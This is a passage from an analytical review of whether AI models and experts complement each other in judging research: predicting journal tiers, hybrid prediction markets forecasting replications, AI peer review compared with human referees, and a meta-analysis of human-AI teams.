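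Agreement between the model and the editors could be even more useful in a real journal, where exceptional ideas are rare. The model correctly labelled 23 of the 30 exceptional pitches and wrongly gave that label to 15 of the other 90. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 submissions were exceptional, the model would label about 197 as exceptional and be right on 38, or one in five. The editors' vote would be right about equally often but would find only 11 of the 50. If the model's errors and the editors' errors are independent within each tier, about 55% of the submissions that both label exceptional would be exceptional.

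The editors' rates are based on only eight votes for "exceptional", so the 55% is very rough. Every pitch in the study also came from a published article, whereas journals receive many submissions that no journal will publish. Gong and colleagues didn't test a rule for combining the two sets of judgments, so the study shows an opportunity for complementarity but not that anyone can achieve it.

### What does a journal's tier measure?

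A journal's tier reflects what editors and referees selected in the past. They judged the whole paper, including how well the authors carried out the study and wrote it up. An excellent study of a modest idea can therefore appear in a higher-tier journal than a good idea tested with weak data.

A model can therefore score well by learning the field's publishing habits, whether or not it can recognise a good idea. Some journals specialise in a topic or type of paper that can be recognised from a pitch. *Leadership Quarterly* is in the fair tier, so a pitch about leadership is more likely to belong to that tier. The *Academy of Management Review*, in the exceptional tier, publishes theory rather than empirical studies, so a pitch that mentions no data is more likely to be exceptional.

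Journal tiers are even easier to guess in economics, where a model could get many right from the topic alone. The bottom tier includes *Agricultural Economics*, *Post-Soviet Affairs* and the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, while the five top-tier journals are all general. This may partly explain why the best fine-tuned model reached 69.5% in economics, although it also had more training data there. The bottom tier also includes *Quantitative Economics*, which the Econometric Society publishes alongside the top-tier *Econometrica*. A model trained on this list would learn to place *Quantitative Economics* papers in the bottom tier, but an economist asked to judge an idea's quality would have no reason to.

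The pitches also include details of study design and, in at least one case, a hint of the results. One of the printed examples describes an experiment comparing video gaming with volleyball on job applicants' résumés, and its mention of "actual hiring biases" hints at what the study found. Another describes a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. If better journals publish more elaborate designs, a model can use that pattern too.

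To test whether the models depended on such details, Gong and colleagues reduced each pitch to a short statement of the research question. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller fine-tuned model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. So GPT-4.1 didn't depend mainly on wording or study design. The short statements still reveal the topic, though, so this test can't rule out topic as a cue. Comparing pitches on the same topic from different tiers would be more informative.

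Testing the models on other fields is a better check, because the journals and the topics they usually publish are different. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned only on management averaged 37.9% in the seven other fields. Its lead over guessing was 30 percentage points in management and 13 elsewhere. Some of what the model learned therefore seems to be general, but most of its advantage was specific to management. That advantage could include real knowledge of the field as well as patterns in what its journals publish.

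Publishing habits also change over time. When Gong and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models on articles from 2015 to 2020, it classified 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on newer articles. The version trained on older articles rated too many pitches as exceptional, which they attribute to top journals having become harder to get into. They conclude that such models will need regular retraining. But if journals relied on the models when choosing papers, the new training data would increasingly reflect the models' own ratings.

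### The authors' reply

Gong and colleagues accept that journal decisions are a proxy for quality, and that journals tend to favour incremental work, established methods and dominant schools of thought. But they argue that some fields have no independent way to verify quality, and that in those fields the long-run consensus of institutions is "the operational definition of taste".

This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to predict where work will be published. It is less convincing for a funder who wants to find good ideas that journals overlook, since a model trained on journal decisions will tend to miss them too. The definition also makes it impossible for the journals to be wrong, even though Gong and colleagues list ways the journals are biased.

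They add that noise in the labels affects every judge equally, so the comparison between models and people is still fair. That is true of random noise, such as a paper drawing an unusually harsh referee, but not of consistent preferences, which the fine-tuned models could learn from thousands of examples. The editors also had a different task, since the survey asked them to rate the quality of the idea.

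On some of the 32 pitches where only the model was right, the editors may have correctly recognized a good idea that appeared in a minor journal, or a weak one that appeared in a famous journal. The table counts these judgments as mistakes, but they are cases where an expert could correct a bias in the model. We can't tell from journal tiers how many such cases there are, so the table may understate what the editors could contribute.

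### Citations as an alternative

Citations provide a partly separate verdict on a paper because they come from later researchers rather than its editors and referees. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model called Scientific Judge, because they reflect a research community's verdict over a long period. Each training example gives the titles and abstracts of two papers and identifies the one with more citations in relative terms. Scientific Judge then scores ideas from a second model, Scientific Thinker, to train it to propose ideas likely to have a high impact. If Scientific Judge has learned to favour fashionable topics, Scientific Thinker will learn to propose them.

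Another benchmark, TastyBench, ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which introduces TastyBench, measures this speed as the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citation count over time. The reasoning is that a paper that helps other researchers make progress should gather citations quickly, and that counting citations requires no expert judges.

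Citations are also biased. A paper in a crowded field has more potential citers, and a paper in a famous journal has more readers, so citations partly reflect the journal's decision. They can still reveal some mistaken decisions, such as when many researchers go on to use an article from a minor journal. The management articles are too recent for this, but in a few years their citations could help show whether the model or the editors judged better on the 45 pitches where only one of them matched the journal's tier.

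## Forecasting replications: markets of researchers and trading programs

Journal tiers and citations reflect what other researchers thought of a study. A replication, which repeats the study with new data, checks the finding more directly, and its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the study. It usually counts as successful if the new effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. A replication can still fail by chance when the original finding is true.

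About half of the findings in the social and behavioural sciences replicate when retested. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. The replication rate by paper was 49%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

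Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had researchers and computer programs bet on the same replications. They conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed markets of only researchers or only programs, but their published prices don't support this. The programs, which they call agents, are much simpler than the systems in the previous sections. They are not language models and don't read the papers.

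### How a market turns trades into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 62 cents, the market's forecast is 62%. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to profit by buying at that price, and buying pushes the price up.

A small market may not have a seller for every buyer. These markets therefore use a logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that sets the price and lets anyone trade at any time. Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, give the price of a "will replicate" contract as

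p = e^(βq₁) / (e^(βq₀) + e^(βq₁))

Here q₁ is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold so far, q₀ is the number of "will not replicate" contracts, and β sets how far each trade moves the price. Buying n more "will replicate" contracts costs

(1/β) × ln[ (e^(βq₀) + e^(β(q₁ + n))) / (e^(βq₀) + e^(βq₁)) ]

Suppose β is 0.05 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50 cents. A researcher buys ten "will replicate" contracts. The price rises to e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or 62 cents, and the purchase costs 20 × ln[(1 + e^0.5)/2], or $5.62. The first contract costs 51 cents and the tenth 62 cents. The researcher gains $4.38 if the finding replicates and loses $5.62 if it doesn't.

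If the researcher thinks the chance is 70%, the ten contracts are worth $7 on average, for an expected profit of $1.38. The researcher can expect to gain by buying more until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes about 17 contracts in total. Because traders have this incentive to move the price towards what they believe, the final price can serve as a forecast.

If β were 0.01, the same ten contracts would raise the price only to 52.5 cents. So β affects how far a trader with a fixed budget can move the price, which matters when people and programs trade together. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in an open review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, that the final settings of the 2026 markets are unpublished.

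### Who traded

Chakravorti and colleagues trained the agents on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. A separate program described each paper by 41 features, including its statistical results, authors, journal and funding. Each agent represents one of the earlier studies. If that study replicated, the agent buys only "will replicate" contracts. Otherwise it buys only "will not replicate" contracts. An agent buys when a new paper's features are close enough to those of its own study and the price is low enough. Training keeps the agents that make money, copies them with random changes, and removes the ones that lose.

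The human traders were 97 researchers who had or were working towards doctorates. They traded on 30 studies, five in each of six fields, whose replication results were still unpublished when the markets ran in April 2023. Participants received the papers two days early and had $25 to trade on each study, while each agent had $500 so that it wouldn't run out. The markets stayed open for 12 hours. At the end of each five-study event, the organisers picked one market at random and paid people what they had made in it.

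Agents traded on all 30 studies, both alone and in hybrid markets with researchers. Researchers traded without agents only on the 15 studies in economics, sociology and psychology, so we can test whether the hybrid markets beat both agents alone and researchers alone only on those 15.

People in a hybrid market can see and react to the price that the agents are moving, so the market isn't a combination rule. In a survey afterwards, most participants said they relied on their own beliefs about the findings, but some said they followed the price trend.

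### The hybrid did not beat the researchers

The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the final price and the outcome, where a replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A price of 0.62 has an error of 0.38 if the finding replicates and 0.62 if it doesn't.

| Field | Researchers alone | Hybrid | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
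| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| **Average of these three** | **0.443** | **0.453** | **0.484** |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |

The hybrid was clearly ahead of the researchers in sociology, clearly behind in psychology and level in economics. Over the 15 studies, the researchers' error was 0.010 lower than the hybrid's, with a standard error of 0.056 for the difference, calculated from the published prices. Over all 30 studies, the hybrid's error was 0.016 lower than the agents', with a standard error of 0.027. Either difference could easily reverse with new studies. The experiment therefore hasn't shown that hybrids are worse than researchers alone, but it offers no evidence of complementarity.

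Mean absolute error is also poorly suited to detecting complementarity on yes-or-no questions. The error of an average of two prices is the average of their errors, so averaging can never beat the better forecaster. The measure also rewards overconfidence. Since 17 of the 30 findings replicated, forecasting 100% for every study would have given an error of 0.433, lower than the hybrid's 0.454.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, doesn't have these faults. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the 15 shared studies, the published prices score 0.244 for the researchers, 0.258 for the hybrid and 0.262 for the agents, so only the researchers did better than always answering 50%, and only slightly.

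A plain average of the researchers' and agents' prices scores 0.239, slightly better than either alone. Replacing the agents' prices with 50% for every study does better still, at 0.234. The gain comes from making the researchers' prices less extreme, which doesn't require the agents' information about particular studies.

### The failures that only researchers predicted

All 30 of the agents' markets closed between 0.61 and 0.76, so the agents predicted that every finding would replicate and were right on the 17 that did. The hybrid was right on 16. On the 15 studies with all three kinds of market, the researchers were right on nine, the agents on eight and the hybrid on seven.

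Here is how the researchers' and the agents' predictions overlapped on those 15 studies:

| | Researchers right | Researchers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents right** | 5 | 3 |
| **Agents wrong** | 4 | 3 |

At least one of the two was right on 12 of the 15, an either-correct upper bound of 80%. However, answering "yes" every time, without reading any of the papers, would have produced the same answers as the agents. The prices also stayed within such a narrow band that a combination rule could learn very little from them about when to trust the agents.

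The four studies that only the researchers got right were all failures to replicate. These are the studies where an expert could add most to a forecaster that never predicts failure. But the hybrid market predicted that all four would replicate, at prices between 0.57 and 0.68, while the researchers on their own had priced them between 0.17 and 0.46. Over all 30 studies, the hybrid correctly predicted only two of the 13 failures.

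One explanation is that the agents kept buying "will replicate" contracts with money the researchers couldn't match. Another is that the researchers took the rising price as evidence. In interviews about an earlier version of these markets, one participant said they doubted their own estimate after the price moved the other way. The hybrid price was also higher than both the researchers' and the agents' prices in seven of the 15 markets, so it was often not a compromise between them. But the paper doesn't report how participants were divided between the human-only and hybrid markets, so some of the difference could come from who was trading in each.

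The hybrid did better than the researchers and the agents on only one measure, which was ranking findings that replicated above those that failed. Across all pairs of one replicated and one failed finding from the 15 studies, the hybrid gave the replicated finding the higher price in 75% of pairs, compared with 66% for the researchers and 60% for the agents. Its average price was 0.70 although only 53% of the findings replicated, so its prices may have been in a reasonable order but too high. Recalibration could fix that, given enough past markets. With only 15 studies, though, these percentages are very uncertain, and the comparison with the researchers depends on a price that may be a mistake.

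### One doubtful price

The doubtful price is for a sociology study that did replicate. The table gives the researchers' final price as 0.23 but labels their prediction "replicated", and these can't both be right. The hybrid price was 0.77, which is exactly 1 minus 0.23, so someone may have recorded the price of the "will not replicate" contract instead.

If the researchers' price was really 0.77, their error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's. Their average error over the three fields falls from 0.443 to 0.407, and the 66% above becomes 77%, slightly better than the hybrid. If the label is wrong instead, the published error figures don't change.

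The text and the table also disagree about economics. According to the text, the researchers outperformed the hybrid, but in the table the hybrid has the lower error, 0.411 against 0.414. The text may be referring to the number of correct calls, since the researchers called four of the five economics studies correctly and the hybrid only three.

The number of participants is also unclear, because the counts for the six events add up to 214, more than twice the 97 researchers in the study. Either many people traded outside their own discipline, or the counts include people who never traded. Chakravorti and colleagues mention that a fair number of participants made no trades in several markets.

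### What five studies can show

With only five studies per field, a single study can reverse a ranking. In marketing, the hybrid gave a price of 0.35 to a finding that replicated, and the agents gave it 0.76. Without that study, the hybrid's error in marketing would be lower than the agents' (0.451 versus 0.478).

In their review, Chocolate Lobster and colleagues ask why the agents did worst in psychology, which supplied 252 of their 402 training studies. The likely reason is that only two of five psychology findings happened to replicate, compared with three of five in every other field. A forecaster who always gives findings a 0.67 chance of replicating has an error of about 0.53 when two of five replicate and 0.47 when three do. The agents' errors were similar, at 0.528 in psychology and between 0.430 and 0.480 elsewhere, so their ranking by field is almost no evidence of where their training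 worked.

An earlier pilot has the same weakness. In *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2023) ran hybrid markets on 12 studies with 33 graduate students. The mean error was 0.497 for the hybrid markets and 0.552 for agents alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Forecasting 50% for every study would have given an error of 0.500. The pilot had no human-only markets, so it couldn't show whether the agents helped the students.

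In the pilot, agents on their own made no trades in five of the 12 markets because the papers were too unlike their training examples. Abstaining in this way, a form of selective prediction, can be useful. The 2023 paper on artificial markets reports that an earlier version was 89.4% accurate on the findings its agents traded on, which were only about a third of the total. In the 2026 experiment, the agents produced a price for every study, and the prices did not clearly show which ones to ignore.

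### Text models and the SCORE programme

The idea of combining people and machines to forecast replications is older than these markets. In 2020, Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi published *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), they first used two million abstracts to map which words tend to appear together in scientific writing. They then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. The model used the papers' wording but not their statistics.

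On papers it hadn't seen, the model was right 65% to 78% of the time, which Yang and colleagues considered comparable to prediction markets. Their abstract, reprinted in MURI's *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), proposes combining human and machine intelligence but gives accuracy figures only for the model. These figures suggest that the model could be a cheap substitute for the markets, but they don't show that adding it to the markets would improve their forecasts.

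Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) raised doubts about this approach in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*. They examined a successor model that Youyou and colleagues had trained on 388 replicated studies and applied to more than 14,000 papers. They found that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the model's predictions tracked language style, which has no causal connection to whether a finding replicates.

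A much larger test came from SCORE, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded to find faster ways of judging research. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers, and supplied all 30 test studies for the hybrid markets. Two teams collected human forecasts, one through prediction markets and the other through structured group discussion. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked these forecasts against 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. When a finding that replicated was compared with one that failed, both methods had given the higher forecast to the one that replicated about 76% of the time.

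SCORE's three automated systems, one of which used markets of trading agents, did worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems failed to separate findings that replicated from those that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, which is unpromising for complementarity because a system that predicted them perfectly would repeat all the experts' mistakes.

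Human markets aren't a very high standard either. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the markets were 73% accurate in that pool and 64% accurate in its own 28 studies. In both sets, the average price was 13 or 14 percentage points above the share of findings that replicated. The agents' average price in the 2026 experiment was also ten points too high, so averaging it with the researchers' price would still overestimate the replication rate.

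Whether the original p-value was below 0.005 predicts replication nearly as well as the market price. In the pooled data, 74% of findings below that threshold replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings above it. This simple split had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome, compared with 0.58 for the market price. Experts can already see the p-value, so a model has to use other information to add to their forecasts.

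### Newer automated forecasts

Automated forecasts have improved since SCORE's systems. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in which teams could use language models, agents built on them, or any other automated method. The first-round results are in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), and two later rounds followed:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
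|---|---|---|---|
| Findings scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the second round, teams could train on the outcomes from the first. About 78% of the findings in the top fifth of forecasts replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. The third round used health research instead of SCORE's findings, and the forecasts were less well calibrated. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many findings to replicate, because only 46% did, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. The gap in replication rates between the top and bottom fifths stayed large, so recalibrating the forecasts might correct much of the error.

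The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats them as a solution. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first round and 63% in the second. According to the preprint, the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same findings, depending on the comparison. The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE's experts predicted the results of 132 replications with about 75% accuracy. The published summaries don't separate language models from the other methods.

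These models' forecasts would be much more useful to combine with researchers' forecasts than those of agents that predict success every time, but no one seems to have published a test of the combination. Much of the data for such a test may already exist, because SCORE's participants forecast about 3,000 papers and the first two rounds used SCORE's replications. For each finding with both kinds of forecast, someone could average the two, using weights fitted on other findings, and compare Brier scores. Recalibrating the human and automated forecasts first would show whether any gain came from different information or only from less extreme probabilities.

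## Reviewing papers: do models and experts find the same flaws?

Reviews are harder to score than replication forecasts. Forecasters all answer the same question, which the replication eventually settles, but referees choose what to criticise, and nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws to check their criticisms against. Referees' overall verdicts are a poor substitute for such a list because they vary between committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

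Researchers therefore often measure overlap, meaning how many of one reviewer's criticisms another reviewer also makes. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang et al., 2023), found that GPT-4's criticisms overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other.

Low overlap between two reviews is a reason to combine them only if the flaws they name are real. Suppose a paper has 20 real flaws and two careful reviewers each name five of them at random. On average they will have only one or two in common, so combining their reviews catches more flaws. Two careless reviewers who each invent five objections will probably have none in common, but combining their reviews only produces a longer list of false objections.

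Merging a model's list of flaws with an expert's never loses a real flaw, so a test of complementarity must also count false alarms. A simple test is whether the merged list has fewer missed flaws and false alarms in total than either list alone.

### Models repeat each other more than experts do

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers in South Africa compared four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each) with seven experts in fields such as oncology and virology. They collected 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts appraised each paper, and the models answered the same questions.

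The researchers compared 75 sets of written answers on topics such as a study's limitations. GPT-5 scored the overlap between each pair of answers from 0 to 4, without knowing which model it was assessing. The models' answers overlapped with each other much more than the experts' answers did. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different but compatible ones. A model's answers overlapped with an expert's about as much as another expert's did.

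Some of the agreement between models may come from the length of their answers. The models often listed several points where an expert gave one or two, so they had more chances to match each other, as the researchers acknowledge. On multiple-choice questions and ratings, the models agreed with each other no more than the experts did.

The models' extra points were mostly accurate. In 62 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 added something the experts hadn't mentioned, and the paper supported it every time. In 67 answers, GPT-5 left out something the experts had mentioned. The smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, made additions in 69 answers, seven of which contained errors.

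The claim that AI can match experts is based on a different test, which measures whether adding a model's answers to the experts' lowers the group's agreement. GPT-5 passed this test, but so would a model that agreed with the experts about everything, and that model would add nothing to their judgment.

A smaller part of the study comes closer to testing complementarity. A trainee clinician-scientist found 13 places where the papers contradicted themselves, and the team then discussed them. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found five that the trainee had missed. It raised two false alarms.

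| | Known contradictions missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Both lists merged | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The merged list is better than either alone unless a false alarm is at least two and a half times as bad as a missed contradiction. This is complementarity, but with a trainee instead of an expert. The merged list shows no misses only because the table leaves out any contradictions that both missed.

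GPT-5 had trouble finding the contradictions in a full paper, but it found 12 of the 13 when the researchers showed it only the relevant passages. Using it this way would require someone to know which passages to show it.

### Scientists rate the criticisms

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI reviewers, which could read the papers' code and search the web. Each AI reviewer could make up to five criticisms per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer. A "fully positive" criticism got the top rating on all three.

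| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human referee, but a larger share of its criticisms were rated fully positive. The five-item limit may have helped by encouraging the models to leave out minor points, whereas human referees averaged about nine criticisms each. The best human referees still received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 to 259).

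The low overlap mostly reflected valid criticisms that only one side made. Of the AI criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct and 48% fully positive. The three AI reviewers together missed 41% of the fully positive human criticisms.

These figures suggest that AI and human reviews complement each other. An AI review adds more than four correct new criticisms for every wrong one, and the human reviews contain many good points that the models missed. The case is weaker for an editor who wants only criticisms rated fully positive, because about half of the AI's new ones fall short of that. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether editors made better decisions with the merged reviews.

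The ratings are somewhat uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But they rated most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

The scientists' comments help explain why people and models found different flaws. The scientists praised the models most often for checking statistics and reading code. One was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its code, a check the scientist rarely did because it took so long.

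The experts' most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. The models also sometimes reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude listed a known bias as uncorrected in an air-quality study, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation for it.

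### A second model or a second expert?

Kim and colleagues paired up criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and counted how often the two made the same point. This happened in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two humans, and 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI.

By a rough measure that accounts for review length, models repeat each other three times as often as people do. The first two figures differ by a factor of six, but human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. Multiplying each rate by the average length of a review gives a fairer comparison. An AI criticism had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, while a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's.

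The first model is still a useful addition. One AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human referee made, about the same share as another human did (26%). But three AI reviewers together made only 46%, when they would have made about 61% if each had found criticisms independently. Three people might also fall short of 61%, because some flaws are more obvious than others. Even so, the high overlap between models suggests that a panel with one model would usually gain more new points from another expert than from another model.

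In the South African study, the models also tended to leave out the same things, such as problems with the sample size, but the two smaller models made none of the same factual mistakes. A second model might therefore be more useful for checking the first model's claims than for finding what it missed, although there were too few mistakes to be sure.

A second expert is independent only if they don't rely on the same model. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 in full, against the conference's rules. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately use similar models will make correlated errors. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* proposes giving an AI assessment to only one of two reviewers, so that the other investigates the paper independently.

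### Planted and confirmed errors

Researchers can plant errors in papers so that they know in advance which flaws a reviewer should find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did this with psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did it with astrophysics and machine learning papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the system that reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Jayaram and colleagues instead used real errors that had led to corrections or retractions of mathematics and computer science papers.

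| Test | Errors | Caught by the best system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | Under 10% for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | Under 10% for most systems |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | 64% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 | 90% | Not reported |

None of these tests gave the same papers to human reviewers, so they can't show whether models and people complement each other or which errors both would have missed. People are not very good at this task either. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine errors planted in reports of medical trials. Those errors and papers were different from the ones used to test the models, so the comparison is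 loose.

All 29 real errors had got past the authors and any referees before publication. Google's tool found 26 of them, and a single request to the same underlying model found 16, so a model can catch errors that people missed. But the test includes no errors that people caught before publication, so it doesn't measure how often the model misses errors that people catch. Some of the retractions may have been in the model's training data.

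Litvak's results partly contradict the finding that models repeat each other. The best system found 71 errors, but the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times produced no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems. Kim and colleagues' five-item limit may have pushed their models towards the same obvious points, whereas Litvak's general-purpose models made 20 to 70 comments per paper.

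Those extra comments have a downside. The 11 systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and nobody checked how many were false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did check, using copies of the papers without planted errors. But they counted only clear claims, so a vague but mistaken complaint would not have counted as a false alarm.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about the omission. If so, experts might catch some omissions that even a large group of models misses, but no one has tested experts on these papers.

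Planted errors may also favour models. Researchers in all three studies that planted errors used language models to help create them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which reports a similar test, warns that errors written by models may be the kind that models notice rather than the ones experts care about most.

### Reviews at real conferences

AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in its main review an AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed participants. Among the reviewers and senior committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents thought the AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor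 issues.

These answers suggest that people and the model noticed different things, but they are the opinions of volunteers who knew the reviews came from an AI. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. There was also no comparison group of papers without AI reviews.

Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to ICML and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Among survey respondents, 35% of ICML authors and 12% of STOC authors said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. The authors had missed these problems, but we don't know whether referees would have found them. False alarms seem to have been common, since only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

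*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that ICLR 2025 ran, in which an AI gave feedback on reviewers' comments. Because the AI didn't assess the papers themselves, the experiment can't show whether people and models find different flaws.

### A randomised test with known errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model helps researchers find errors. The experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study and look for mistakes in its code and data. The organisers already knew of errors in the studies but hadn't made them public. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT freely. In the AI-led teams, people had to work through ChatGPT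 and weren't allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

| Average per team | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Researchers using ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT leading | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Errors counted as major if they could affect the paper's main claims. Teams that used ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that either group using ChatGPT raised more false alarms.

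For major errors, then, the combination did not even beat the person alone, which is the easier half of the definition. The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, much weaker than the AI reviewers in the other studies here, so a repeat with current models might turn out differently.

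## When the expert sees the model's answer

The teams that used ChatGPT to look for errors found fewer major errors than the teams that had the same resources but no chatbot. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out, an extra source of information can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly. The loss must therefore have come from how the teams used ChatGPT or from the time it took up. A scientist who consults a model usually works in much the same way, reading its answer and then deciding without a formula for combining it with their own judgment.

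### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive number means the combination did better.

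| Combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they would have done even better by copying its answers. The AI's explanations and confidence figures made no measurable difference.

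Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
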